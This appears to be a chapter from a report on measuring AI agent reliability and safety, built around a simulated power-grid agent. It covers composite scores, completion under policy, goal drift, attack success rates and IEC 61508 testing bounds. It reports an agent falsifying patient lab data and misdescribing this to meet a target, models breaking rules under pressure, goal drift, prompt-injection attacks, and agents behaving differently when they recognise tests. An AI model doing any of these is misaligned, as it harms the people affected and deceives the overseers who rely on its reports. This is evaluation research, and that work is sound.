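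Even a deadlock in every cycle only halves the score. A team that uses 80% of its shared outputs and has a cohesion of 0.9 scores 0.72 with no conflicts and 0.36 with a deadlock in every cycle. The first factor, use of shared outputs, measures whether an agent used a message but not whether the message was true. If one agent passes on a reading from a stuck meter and another bases its plan on it, the team can still get a perfect score for this factor.

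The most serious problem for safety is that duplicated work lowers the team's score. A second agent that independently reruns the power flow duplicates a task, but this kind of check catches errors. A developer who tuned a team to raise this score could end up removing its reviewers.

### A composite score for drones

Component scores get harder to interpret once designers merge them. *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tests language models as controllers of drones that communicate over 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, planned for around 2030. Each mission is a dialogue between the model and a simulated human supervisor. At every turn, the model receives data on the drone, such as its position, speed and battery level, and on the network, such as delay and lost data. It can then call a tool (to set a waypoint, for example), coordinate with another drone to avoid a collision,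 or switch to a network service with less delay.

The benchmark draws on about 113,000 of these dialogues, and the researchers tested 17 models on fixed sets of 50. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the final score as a weighted combination of six parts.

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task outcome | Whether the drone completed the mission and the model kept to the required data format |
| Safety policy | Flight limits: starts at 1.0 and loses fixed amounts for altitude violations and for entering no-fly zones |
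| Tool consistency | Whether the model's tool calls match the results that come back |
| Interaction quality | Whether the dialogue stays grounded in the mission and the speakers take turns |
| Network robustness | How well the model adapts to delays and lost data |
| Communication cost | Whether the model avoids needless text and messages |

Several leading models scored at least 0.95 on both task outcome and safety policy, so these two measures barely distinguished them. Network robustness scores fell by up to 30–40% under degraded network conditions. Scores per second of computing time and per thousand tokens also differed between models by more than a factor of two.

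Ferrag and colleagues write the no-fly rule as a hard constraint. At every time t and for every zone i:

distance(p_t, C_i) ≥ r_i

Here p is the drone's position, C is the centre of the zone and r is its radius. The simulated mission ends if the drone breaks a constraint, but a breach lowers the score by only a fixed number of points, which good results elsewhere can offset.

Suppose, for illustration, that the six parts have equal weights and that entering a no-fly zone deducts 0.30 from the safety score. Drone 1 enters one and scores 0.70 for safety and 0.95 on everything else, which averages 0.908. Drone 2 never enters one and scores 1.00 for safety, but it scores only 0.60 for coping with a weak network. With 0.95 on the other four parts, it averages 0.900. Drone 1 ranks higher, although it may have flown over an airport. Drone 1 would probably also lose some task points for ending the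 mission early, but that only increases the penalty for the violation.

Averages can hide violations even within the safety part. If entering a zone lowered a mission's safety score by 0.50 and nothing else went wrong, a model that entered a zone in one mission out of ten would still average 0.95 for safety.

### When one part is a hard constraint

In a weighted sum where safety has weight w_s and task outcome has weight w_t, a gain of x × w_s / w_t in task outcome cancels a loss of x in safety. Some amount of saved fuel would therefore offset running the town's main line at 101 MW, so no finite weights can express a hard constraint. Raising the safety weight increases the penalty for violations, but the other parts have almost no effect on the score long before that penalty becomes too large to offset. A geometric mean has the same problem unless a single violation reduces the safety part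 to zero.

A combined score can also include qualities that don't belong in it. Raza and colleagues define a "trustworthiness index" that averages an agent's accuracy, its reliability over time, and its alignment or rapport with the user, then reduces the result if the agent serves its own ends. With equal weights and no reduction, an agent that scores 0.7 for accuracy, 0.7 for reliability and 1.0 for rapport gets 0.80, while a more accurate and reliable agent that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.77. The first agent scores higher because the index partly measures whether people like it, which is closer to trust than to trustworthiness.

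A single combined score has some advantages. People who choose an agent without stating weights still weigh one quality against another, but nobody can check how. A fixed formula also makes it easier to track one agent from month to month. Raza and colleagues see a combined score as a way to communicate results to non-technical readers, but warn that it can hide a weak part behind a strong one. For comparing agents, they prefer to list the category scores separately.

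*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also calls a universal trust score "too crude". It proposes trust profiles that each institution interprets according to what a failure would mean in its field. A profile should also report results from different test conditions separately. If an agent succeeds in 98% of 900 ordinary cases and 40% of 100 storm cases, its overall rate is 92.2%, which describes its performance in neither condition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* says that evaluators should never average stress-test results with ordinary ones.

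A profile still leaves open which agent to choose. Raza and colleagues recommend choosing the agent with the best list of scores, but there may be no such agent. G is more accurate than H but less efficient, so neither list is better on every score.

Setting minimum requirements resolves most of these cases. The town could require that no test command takes the main line above 100 MW and that at least 99% of breaker commands carry the right parameters, then compare the remaining agents on cost and speed. If the call precision of G and H is the same for breaker commands as for other calls, both fail, at 95% and 85%, and neither should issue breaker commands, however their scores are weighted. A composite score is still useful for comparing agents that pass every requirement, because a weighted sum does little harm there. The later scorecard for deciding what an agent may do builds on this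 approach.

### Treating a test as a measurement

When an agent only just passes a threshold, error in its score could change the result. Engineers who buy a pressure gauge expect to know how far its readings may be off, and metrology, the science of measurement, has standard methods for estimating this. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory that puts the same emphasis on quantifying the uncertainty of AI outputs.

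*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) applies metrology to whole medical systems built around language models. It treats test cases with known answers like the reference weights that calibrate a scale, periodic retesting like recalibration, and tracing a recommendation to its documented sources like tracing a measurement to a reference standard. Zabolotnii followed this in May 2026 with TRACE, a framework that also includes uncertainty statements.

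An uncertainty statement gives a result with its likely error and the conditions under which it holds. Suppose the town requires an agent to pick the right tool at least 90% of the time, and an agent does so in 184 of 200 tests (92%).

1. Chance in the choice of test cases gives a standard uncertainty of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points.
2. The experts who decided which tool was right sometimes disagree with one another. Suppose this adds a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points.
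3. The usual rule for independent sources of error is to add their squares and take the square root, which gives about 2.4 points.
4. Doubling this gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

The statement would read "92%, plus or minus 5 points, for planned repairs in summer with model version 3.1". The true rate could plausibly be 87%, so the tests have not shown that the agent meets the threshold, although a score of 92% alone would suggest that it does. Running 2,000 tests would shrink the first source of error to 0.6 points, but the total would still be plus or minus 3.2 points, leaving part of the range below 90%. The town would narrow the range more by having its experts agree on clearer rules for what counts as the right tool.

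Zabolotnii and colleagues propose sixteen measures, twelve for the separate layers of a clinical system and four for the whole. They present the set as a starting point that still needs empirical validation and specific thresholds. The measures include the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer changes, the share of referrals to a stronger model or a person that were necessary, and the share of outputs with a complete trail of evidence. Another, "Autonomy Boundary Compliance", is the share of actions within the system's permitted authority. Because it is an average, a high score can hide individual violations. A score of 99.9% over 10,000 actions means ten actions outside that authority.

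The comparison with measuring instruments works well for calibration and repeat testing, but less well for the measurand, the quantity someone intends to measure. Planning ability has no agreed unit, as mass does with the kilogram. Reporting uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. A planning score of 1.08 ± 0.02 would be precise, but it would still rise if the agent padded its plan.

Narrow quantities are easier to define. NIST, the US standards agency, is developing automated probes that run inside an agent's workflow and check its outputs for faults. The team is starting with one task, checking whether an agent's factual claims are well grounded, and stores the results in a machine-readable audit trail. A control room could also start with one narrow measure, such as the share of breaker commands that named the right breaker.

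## Measuring rule violations, goal drift and resistance to attack

An agent can finish a repair on time because it skipped the operator's approval, and an ordinary success rate would count that run as a success. An agent can also follow every rule for an hour and then drift from its task, or obey a forged instruction. Researchers have proposed a measure for each of these failures.

### Completion under policy

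Completion under policy (CuP) counts a task as done only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. For task t:

CuP_t = C_t × 1[no rule broken]

C_t is 1 if the agent completed the task, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true; otherwise each is 0. The overall score is the average over all tasks. If the grid agent completes 90 of 100 simulated repairs but skips an approval in 10 of those 90, its completion rate is 90% and its CuP is 80%.

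*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure with a set of 375 office tasks. The tasks run on GitLab (a site for managing code), the back office of an online shop, and SuiteCRM (a customer database). They come with 3,057 rules of six kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example from the benchmark | Counterpart in the town |
|---|---|---|
| User consent | Ask before deleting a customer record | Ask before opening a breaker |
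| Boundary and scope | A sales assistant may not open financial reports | The agent may not command the main line's breakers |
| Strict execution | Do not invent a bank account number | Do not invent a missing meter reading |
| Hierarchy | Keep new code private, as the company requires, even if the user wants it public | Keep to the 100 MW limit even if the crew is in a hurry |
| Robustness and security | Ignore instructions hidden in a "Job Title" field | Ignore instructions hidden in a work order |
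| Error handling | Report a maintenance notice and stop | Report a solver failure and stop |

The first results are now mostly of historical interest. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% within policy, so about 38% of their successes broke at least one rule. These figures are generous because an agent needed to succeed in only one of three attempts. When all three attempts had to succeed within policy, scores were between 2% and 5%. CuP also fell as rules accumulated, from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more.

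These results may come from an earlier, smaller set of tasks. The conference page for *ST-WebAgentBench* lists 222 tasks, and the reported running time (about 12 hours, at four minutes a task) fits that number better than 375.

A small gap between completion and CuP may mean only that an agent seldom gets far enough into a task for the rules to apply. Levy and colleagues think this explains the small gap for WebVoyager, one of the three agents, which completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% within policy.

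*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The model completed 17.5% of tasks overall and 14.2% within policy. These figures rose to 38.9% and 31.3% with the researchers' method for learning reusable skills. With or without this method, about one in five completed tasks broke a rule. A comparison with the 2024 results would be unreliable because the tests covered only GitLab and SuiteCRM, and no single weighting of the scores for the two sites reproduces the overall scores. Larger models may also do much better.

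### Rules that people can read in two ways

CuP only makes sense if people can agree on whether the agent broke a rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) checked this for τ²-bench, a successor to the airline and shop tests described earlier. The airline's policy forbids changes to "basic economy" flights, but it allows cabin upgrades and changes to flights in other cabins. It does not specify whether an agent may upgrade a passenger first and then change the flight.

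Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like this one. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of runs on those seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest. For two other models the difference was about five points, so the unclear rules lowered the strongest model's score the most. A later version of the benchmark fixed the tasks but not the policy, and it now counts upgrading and then changing as correct in one task and wrong in another.

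Cao also found two ambiguities in the shop's policy, but neither affected any of its 114 tasks, because the shop's software rejected the disputed actions. The shop's rules were also simpler, and two cases are too few to tell whether the software checks or the simpler rules made the difference. Still, this is a good reason to put a rule into the action gate whenever software can check it.

### Breaking a rule to meet a target

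Agents sometimes break rules they understand. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated jobs in which an agent cannot meet its target honestly. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients and described this as correcting data-entry errors.

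A panel of judge models graded each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning a deliberate violation. In an updated version with models from 2025 and 2026, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the twelve models reached at least 25%. It often made little difference whether the instructions ordered the agent to meet the target or only made the target attractive. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules in 42.5% of runs with the order and 45.0% of runs without it.

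Agents can rank differently on how often they break rules and how badly they behave. Llama 4 Maverick committed deliberate violations in 16.2% of runs, against 21.2% for GPT-5.5, but its average grade was worse (1.68 against 0.71), presumably because many more of its runs were careless without being deliberate. A utility that looked only at the rate of deliberate violations would therefore prefer Llama despite its worse average grade.

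The crew's 14:00 deadline could put similar pressure on the grid agent, especially if the older line's meter still showed a small flow at 13:58.

### Compliance and severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure frequency and severity separately and then combine them. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For each task with a violation, they take the worst one and give it a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. The harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights, and the safety score is:

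safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity when one occurs)

An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in one run out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the other 99 has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent that files a shift report in the wrong format in four runs out of 100, and does nothing worse, gets the same score (1 − 0.04 × 0.25).

This tie comes from the weights, which make one high-severity violation equal to two medium ones or four low ones. That ratio would be unacceptable in a control room if "high" includes a death. The highest weight is also 1, so a ten-minute power cut and a fatal accident could count the same. Because only the worst violation in a task counts, ten serious violations in one run score the same as one.

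The harm score can also fall when an agent improves, because it covers only tasks in which something went wrong. If an agent commits four low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 runs, the average weight is 0.4 and the harm score is 0.6. If developers then fix the four minor faults, the harm score drops to 0, while the combined safety score rises from 0.98 to 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging cannot obscure a rare disaster. They also recommend a hard constraint against any decline in the safety metrics. This recommendation is sensible but does not go far enough, because the safety score is itself an average and can also obscure a rare disaster.

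The violations measured on the airline tasks were unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks and giving in to attempts to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The newest models had far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. A judge model did the grading, and its errors matter most when violations are rare.

#### When a few events do most of the harm

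Harm is heavy-tailed when rare events account for most of it. Suppose one switching operation in 100 wrongly cuts off 200 customers for half an hour, a loss of 100 customer-hours. One operation in 10,000 blacks out 50,000 customers for four hours, a loss of 200,000 customer-hours. Averaged over all operations, the small incidents add 1 customer-hour per operation and the blackouts add 20, so the true average is 21.

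A test of 1,000 operations has about a 90% chance of containing no blackout, which would give an average of about 1. With one blackout, the average would be about 201. The test would therefore never give a figure close to the true average of 21. A longer test helps here, but some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite true average, and no amount of testing produces a stable figure for them.

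Engineers can still estimate the harm from a blackout by working out how one would happen and how many people it would affect. That calculation depends on the grid and not on how many blackouts occurred in the test.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over a long task. For example, the grid agent might start the day keeping 5 MW of spare capacity on the main line, as instructed. After a series of messages about fuel costs, it might be running the line at 99 MW by evening, without ever breaking the 100 MW limit.

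Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured two kinds of drift with a simulated investment fund. The agent received a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and then traded for many rounds. In some runs, the researchers used emails and news articles to pressure it to pursue profit instead. In others, they instructed it to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions.

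- **Drift by action** is the fall in the share of the available budget that goes into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the agent normally invests 80% in low-emission stocks but only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.20.
- **Drift by omission** is the rise in the share of the final portfolio in stocks that the agent should have sold. If high-emission stocks make up 45% of the portfolio instead of the normal 5%, the score is 0.40.

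The score for omission was usually larger. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks after its goal changed back but failed to sell the old ones. In the town, the agent might stop making temporary changes once the repair ended but leave the generator running all night.

Al-Refai and colleagues write that even the best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted detectably after about 100,000 interactions. The original report instead found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, not interactions, in the hardest setting. The longest temporary phase had 64 rounds and used just over 90,000 tokens, or about 1,400 per round. At that rate, 100,000 rounds would take around 140 million tokens, far more than anyone tested.

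The good result also depended on the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs that required a change of goal, but the prompt in those runs told it to ignore everything except its goal. When the goal was profit and the prompt only stated it, the model's drift score rose above 0.9 under pressure.

Long conversations seem to cause drift mainly through the examples they contain. Most models drifted much less when the temporary phase was replaced with filler text of the same length. Drift increased when the phase was filled with meaningless replies from the agent, apparently because models copied the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

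Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models because it is too easy. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal through 30 rounds of pressure, with only minor fluctuations.

However, when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After long temporary phases, many of the newer models invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings, so they still drifted by omission.

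This matters for any control room that changes agents between shifts or upgrades its model halfway through a job. A new agent that is otherwise reliable could start accepting stale meter readings because the log it inherits shows the previous agent doing so repeatedly. Testing the new agent only with an empty log would miss this. It should be safer to give the new agent a summary of current limits and unfinished tasks, written by software from the equipment's actual state, than the old agent's full history.

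Some apparent drift is a reaction to unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after the prompt explicitly told it to use existing holdings as well as new money. Drift is also not always harmful. In a second test, Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency room where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so an agent that put the sickest patients first would score as drifting. A drift score measures whether the agent followed its goal, so somebody still has to validate the goal.

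### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their metrics, so an agent with a high reliability score may still be easy to manipulate.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Al-Refai and colleagues report that automated attacks rarely succeeded against some defences, while people who kept attacking a model over several turns succeeded up to 75% of the time.

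The result also depends on what the judge counts as success. Suppose a forged work order persuades the town's agent to propose opening the wrong breaker, and the gate blocks the command. The attack succeeded against the agent but failed against the whole system. Engineers should report both results, because the result for the agent alone shows how much the town relies on its gate.

Chen and colleagues tested agents on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in web content. With GPT-5.4-mini, 20.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent had no library of learned skills. One existing method for learning skills from successful runs raised this to as much as 77.5%, while their own method lowered it to 2.5%. An attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini would therefore mean little without a description of the rest of the agent.

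The rates are consistent with a set of 40 attacks, so 2.5% would be a single success. With so few attacks, the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be as high as 13%.

Weak agents can look secure here too. In a larger test with the same method, no attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-plus and 1.2% succeeded against OpenCUA-7B. But Qwen3.6-plus completed 88.1% of its legitimate tasks and OpenCUA-7B only 21.4%, so OpenCUA-7B may have been unable to do what the attackers wanted.

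A fixed set of attacks cannot give a failure rate for deployment, because real attackers look for weaknesses. If one attack in 84 works, someone who picks attacks at random succeeds 1.2% of the time, but someone who can practise on a copy of the agent will find the one that works and use it every time. Developers can also train an agent to resist a published set without making it safer against new attacks. The failure rate also depends on how many people will attack the town's grid and what access they will have, which the set does not measure.

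A fixed set is still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness. Similarly, Li and colleagues recommend their benchmark for comparing models and versions, but not for estimating how often incidents will occur in use.

### Counting violations on the grid

The town first needs rules that two engineers would apply in the same way. "Keep the main line within its rating" doesn't specify which rating applies, whether a predicted overload counts, or how long the flow must exceed the rating to count as a violation. A better version would be "From May to September, no meter reading on the main line exceeds 100 MW". The town should record bad commands that the gate blocked under a separate heading, because they are evidence about the agent even though they never overloaded the line.

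Cao's audit checks for rules that are clear on their own but conflict when combined. Suppose the agent may adjust the generator without asking, but the operator must approve any action that raises the flow on the main line. Reducing the generator's output raises that flow, so the action is allowed under the first rule but needs approval under the second. Someone should decide before the tests begin which rule takes priority, or two graders could score the same run differently.

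The town could then sort violations into four grades by the harm they caused or could easily have caused.

| Grade | Example | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Procedure | The log lacks the text that the operator approved | Share of runs |
| 2. Limit broken, with time to recover | The main line carries 110 MW for four minutes, within its emergency time limit | Number of cases, highest flow and longest duration |
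| 3. Damage or unplanned disconnection | An overload damages the line, or a street loses power | Every case, with its cause |
| 4. Danger to life or loss of the whole town's supply | The older line becomes live while the crew is on it, or the main line trips | Every case, and no approval until engineers have found and fixed the cause |

A brief overload usually belongs in grade 2, but the grade depends on what else is happening. If the main line carries 130 MW while the older line is out, automatic protection may disconnect the main line and black out the town. The run should still count as grade 4 if the generator happens to pick up its share of the load a few seconds before the line would have been disconnected, because grading only by the outcome would reward the agent for luck.

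Evaluators should not add up violations weighted by grade, because an agent could then offset a blackout by avoiding brief overloads. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 simulated repairs on time, and 60 of those repairs involve a violation: 52 of grade 1, 7 of grade 2 and 1 of grade 4. Its CuP is 84%. Even if the other 100 runs involved no violations, the useful finding for the operator would be the grade 4 case, in which the agent ordered the older line back into service with the crew still on it.

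The engineers should measure drift separately. They could count how many temporary changes, such as extra generation or a lowered limit, the agent reversed on time, and repeat the test with an agent that takes over halfway through. For attacks, they should report how many people tried, for how long and with what access, along with how many attacks got past the agent and how many of those also got past the gate.

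## How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose the town's engineers fix the fault that led the agent to order a line back into service with the crew still on it. They repeat the 1,000 simulated repairs and see no dangerous orders. At the usual 95% confidence, this shows only that the agent gives such an order in fewer than about one repair in 330. To show a rate ten times lower, they would need about ten times as many repairs, again without a failure.

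### The failure bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as disconnecting an overloaded line. It has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with its own band of permitted failure rates. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand if the function has to act less than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or works continuously.

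| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

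The two testing columns give the least testing that would put the failure rate below the top of each band with 95% confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but the standard's SIL 4 band for the probability of failure on demand runs from 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴. Lundteigen and *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, both give this band. As a rate per hour, 10⁻⁵ would be the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, so the figure is hard to interpret without its unit.

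The town's gate received 40 unsafe proposals in a year, so the hourly bands apply to it. Even SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in about 11 years, but the gate missed four unsafe proposals in one year.

A low failure rate is not enough to achieve a SIL. Lundteigen points out that the calculated rates leave out some kinds of failure, so the standard also sets requirements for design, software and working procedures that get stricter at higher levels. She also writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI, partly because training data define an AI system's task only implicitly. ISO and IEC published a technical report on possible ways forward in 2024, and work on a formal standard is under way. Until that standard is published, the bands can be used to assess an agent's failure rate but not to certify the agent.

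### From failure-free trials to a failure rate

If an agent fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the n that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the engineers need 2,995 trials. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p.

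The 95% means that if the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that chance would also depend on what the engineers knew beforehand.

For continuous operation, the chance of no failure in t hours at a rate of λ per hour is e^(−λt), and the same steps give t = 3/λ. Part 7 of the standard (IEC, 2000) lists this result and 4.6/λ for 99% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single system.

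An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of failing such a test, because it may fail at least once in 2,995 trials. Engineers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 trials. They have to decide this before testing starts, because extending a test until the result looks good makes a lucky pass more likely.

### Three versions of the same argument

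Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. A single failure would take about 1.1 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't remove the need for such long testing. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment, in which one program became more reliable with each bug removed. On that trend, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, leaving those that each cause failures very rarely.

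Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of belief. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model of ignorance, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion, or start with very strong evidence from another source.

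*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars and concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability on deaths and injuries. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, the 3/λ rule requires 300 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car does no worse. Measuring the rate precisely, rather than only bounding it, takes many more miles. Paddock told the trade publication GlobalSpec that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million. Fleets have grown a great deal since, but few agents in other fields have comparable exposure.

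The extreme requirements behind these arguments are not unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If a critical system just meets that target, there is still roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing can still be useful at lower reliability levels. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. A utility could realistically run 299 or 2,995 trials of a repair agent, but it would be harder to meet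 the conditions that make those trials valid evidence of the agent's failure rate.

### Twenty-six tasks, five times each

Rabanser and colleagues planned to run each of their 26 verified airline tasks five times, or 130 runs per agent. No agent came close to a perfect score, but if one had succeeded in all 130 runs, and the runs were independent, the formula would give a failure rate below about 2.3%.

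The runs are not independent, because five runs of one task share the same request, database and traps. An agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. If every repeat ended like the first run, the test would amount to only 26 trials, three fewer than the 29 needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 130 runs would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones.

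Repeats are still the right way to measure consistency, which is why Rabanser and colleagues wanted them. To estimate a failure rate, the town should spend the same effort on 130 different repairs, chosen at random from the kinds of work the agent will do. Even these repairs may share a hidden cause of failure. If all 130 use one network model with the wrong rating for the main line, the agent can pass or fail the whole set because of that one number.

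The count also assumes that the engineers notice every failure. If a judge model catches a random 90% of failures, the engineers need about 3,330 trials with no detected failures, instead of 2,995. If the judge never detects one kind of failure, no number of trials can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Exposure and clusters

Once an agent is in use, engineers count failures as they happen, but to calculate a failure rate they also need the exposure, which is the amount of use behind the count. Four failures in 1,000 proposals is a rate of 4 per 1,000 proposals. If the agent made 20,000 tool calls to produce those proposals, the same failures give a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 calls. Both rates are correct, but an agent that makes needless calls looks safer by the second one. The town should choose the unit that matches the hazard, such as commands that move a breaker. Pan and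 colleagues note that collections of incident reports usually lack exposure data, so they can show how agents fail but not how often.

Failures also come in clusters. Suppose the grid agent makes 0, 1, 0, 9, 1 and 1 bad proposals in six equally busy months, and a single frozen meter caused all nine in the fourth month. The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that failures occur independently, in which case the variance equals the mean. Here the counts vary far more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. To measure it, they take the squared gap between each month's count and the expected count, divide it by the expected count, add up the results, and divide by the number of months minus the number of quantities estimated:

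φ = Σ [(actual − expected)² / expected] / (months − quantities estimated)

With an expected count of 2 a month, the sum is 30 and φ is 30/5, or 6. A value near 1 would fit the Poisson model. The correction multiplies the standard error by √φ, so the six-month total becomes 12 ± 8.5 instead of 12 ± 3.5. The engineers therefore know the long-run rate much less precisely than they would after twelve separate failures.

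#### A trend that disappears

Pan and colleagues worked through a real case with test records from four self-driving car companies in California, covering December 2017 to November 2019. The event they counted was a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. They modelled each company's monthly count as:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

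| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | φ | Standard error after widening | β divided by that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −1.3 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −6.0 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −3.5 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +0.3 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo also drove by far the most miles and had the lowest rate.

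Waymo's β of −0.021 means a fall of about 2% a month, which would add up to roughly 40% over two years. The ordinary Poisson standard error was 0.011, so the estimate was 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what the Poisson model allows. Multiplying the standard error by √2.03 to correct for this gives 0.016, which puts the estimate only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%.

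The declines at Cruise and Pony AI are clear even with the widened intervals. The data are not enough to tell whether Waymo improved, so Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring instead of a claim of improvement. The correction doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from new routes or changes in the fleet. Disengagements are also a weak measure of danger, because a car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over.

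The same method would work for agents if their owners kept long-term field logs that link failures to exposure, versions and repairs, but Pan and colleagues found no such log.

### Representative conditions

IEC requires test cases to occur as often as they do in real operation, so the town's 2,995 repairs would have to include storms. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, so a failure-free record at a neighbouring utility is only partial evidence for the town.

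Unlike a relay, an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. This possibility made Apollo Research less confident in Gemini 4 Argon's good results. Suppose the first version of the grid agent skips the operator's approval in 5% of simulated repairs, although it says, when asked separately, that this would be dangerous. A newer version skips approval in only 1%, but mentions more often that it might be in a simulation.

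Engineers who only asked the first version about its intentions would have thought it safer than it was. The newer version may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both, and engineers cannot tell which from the lower rate alone. Tests can also make an agent look worse than it would be in use, for example if the engineers switch off its ordinary safeguards.

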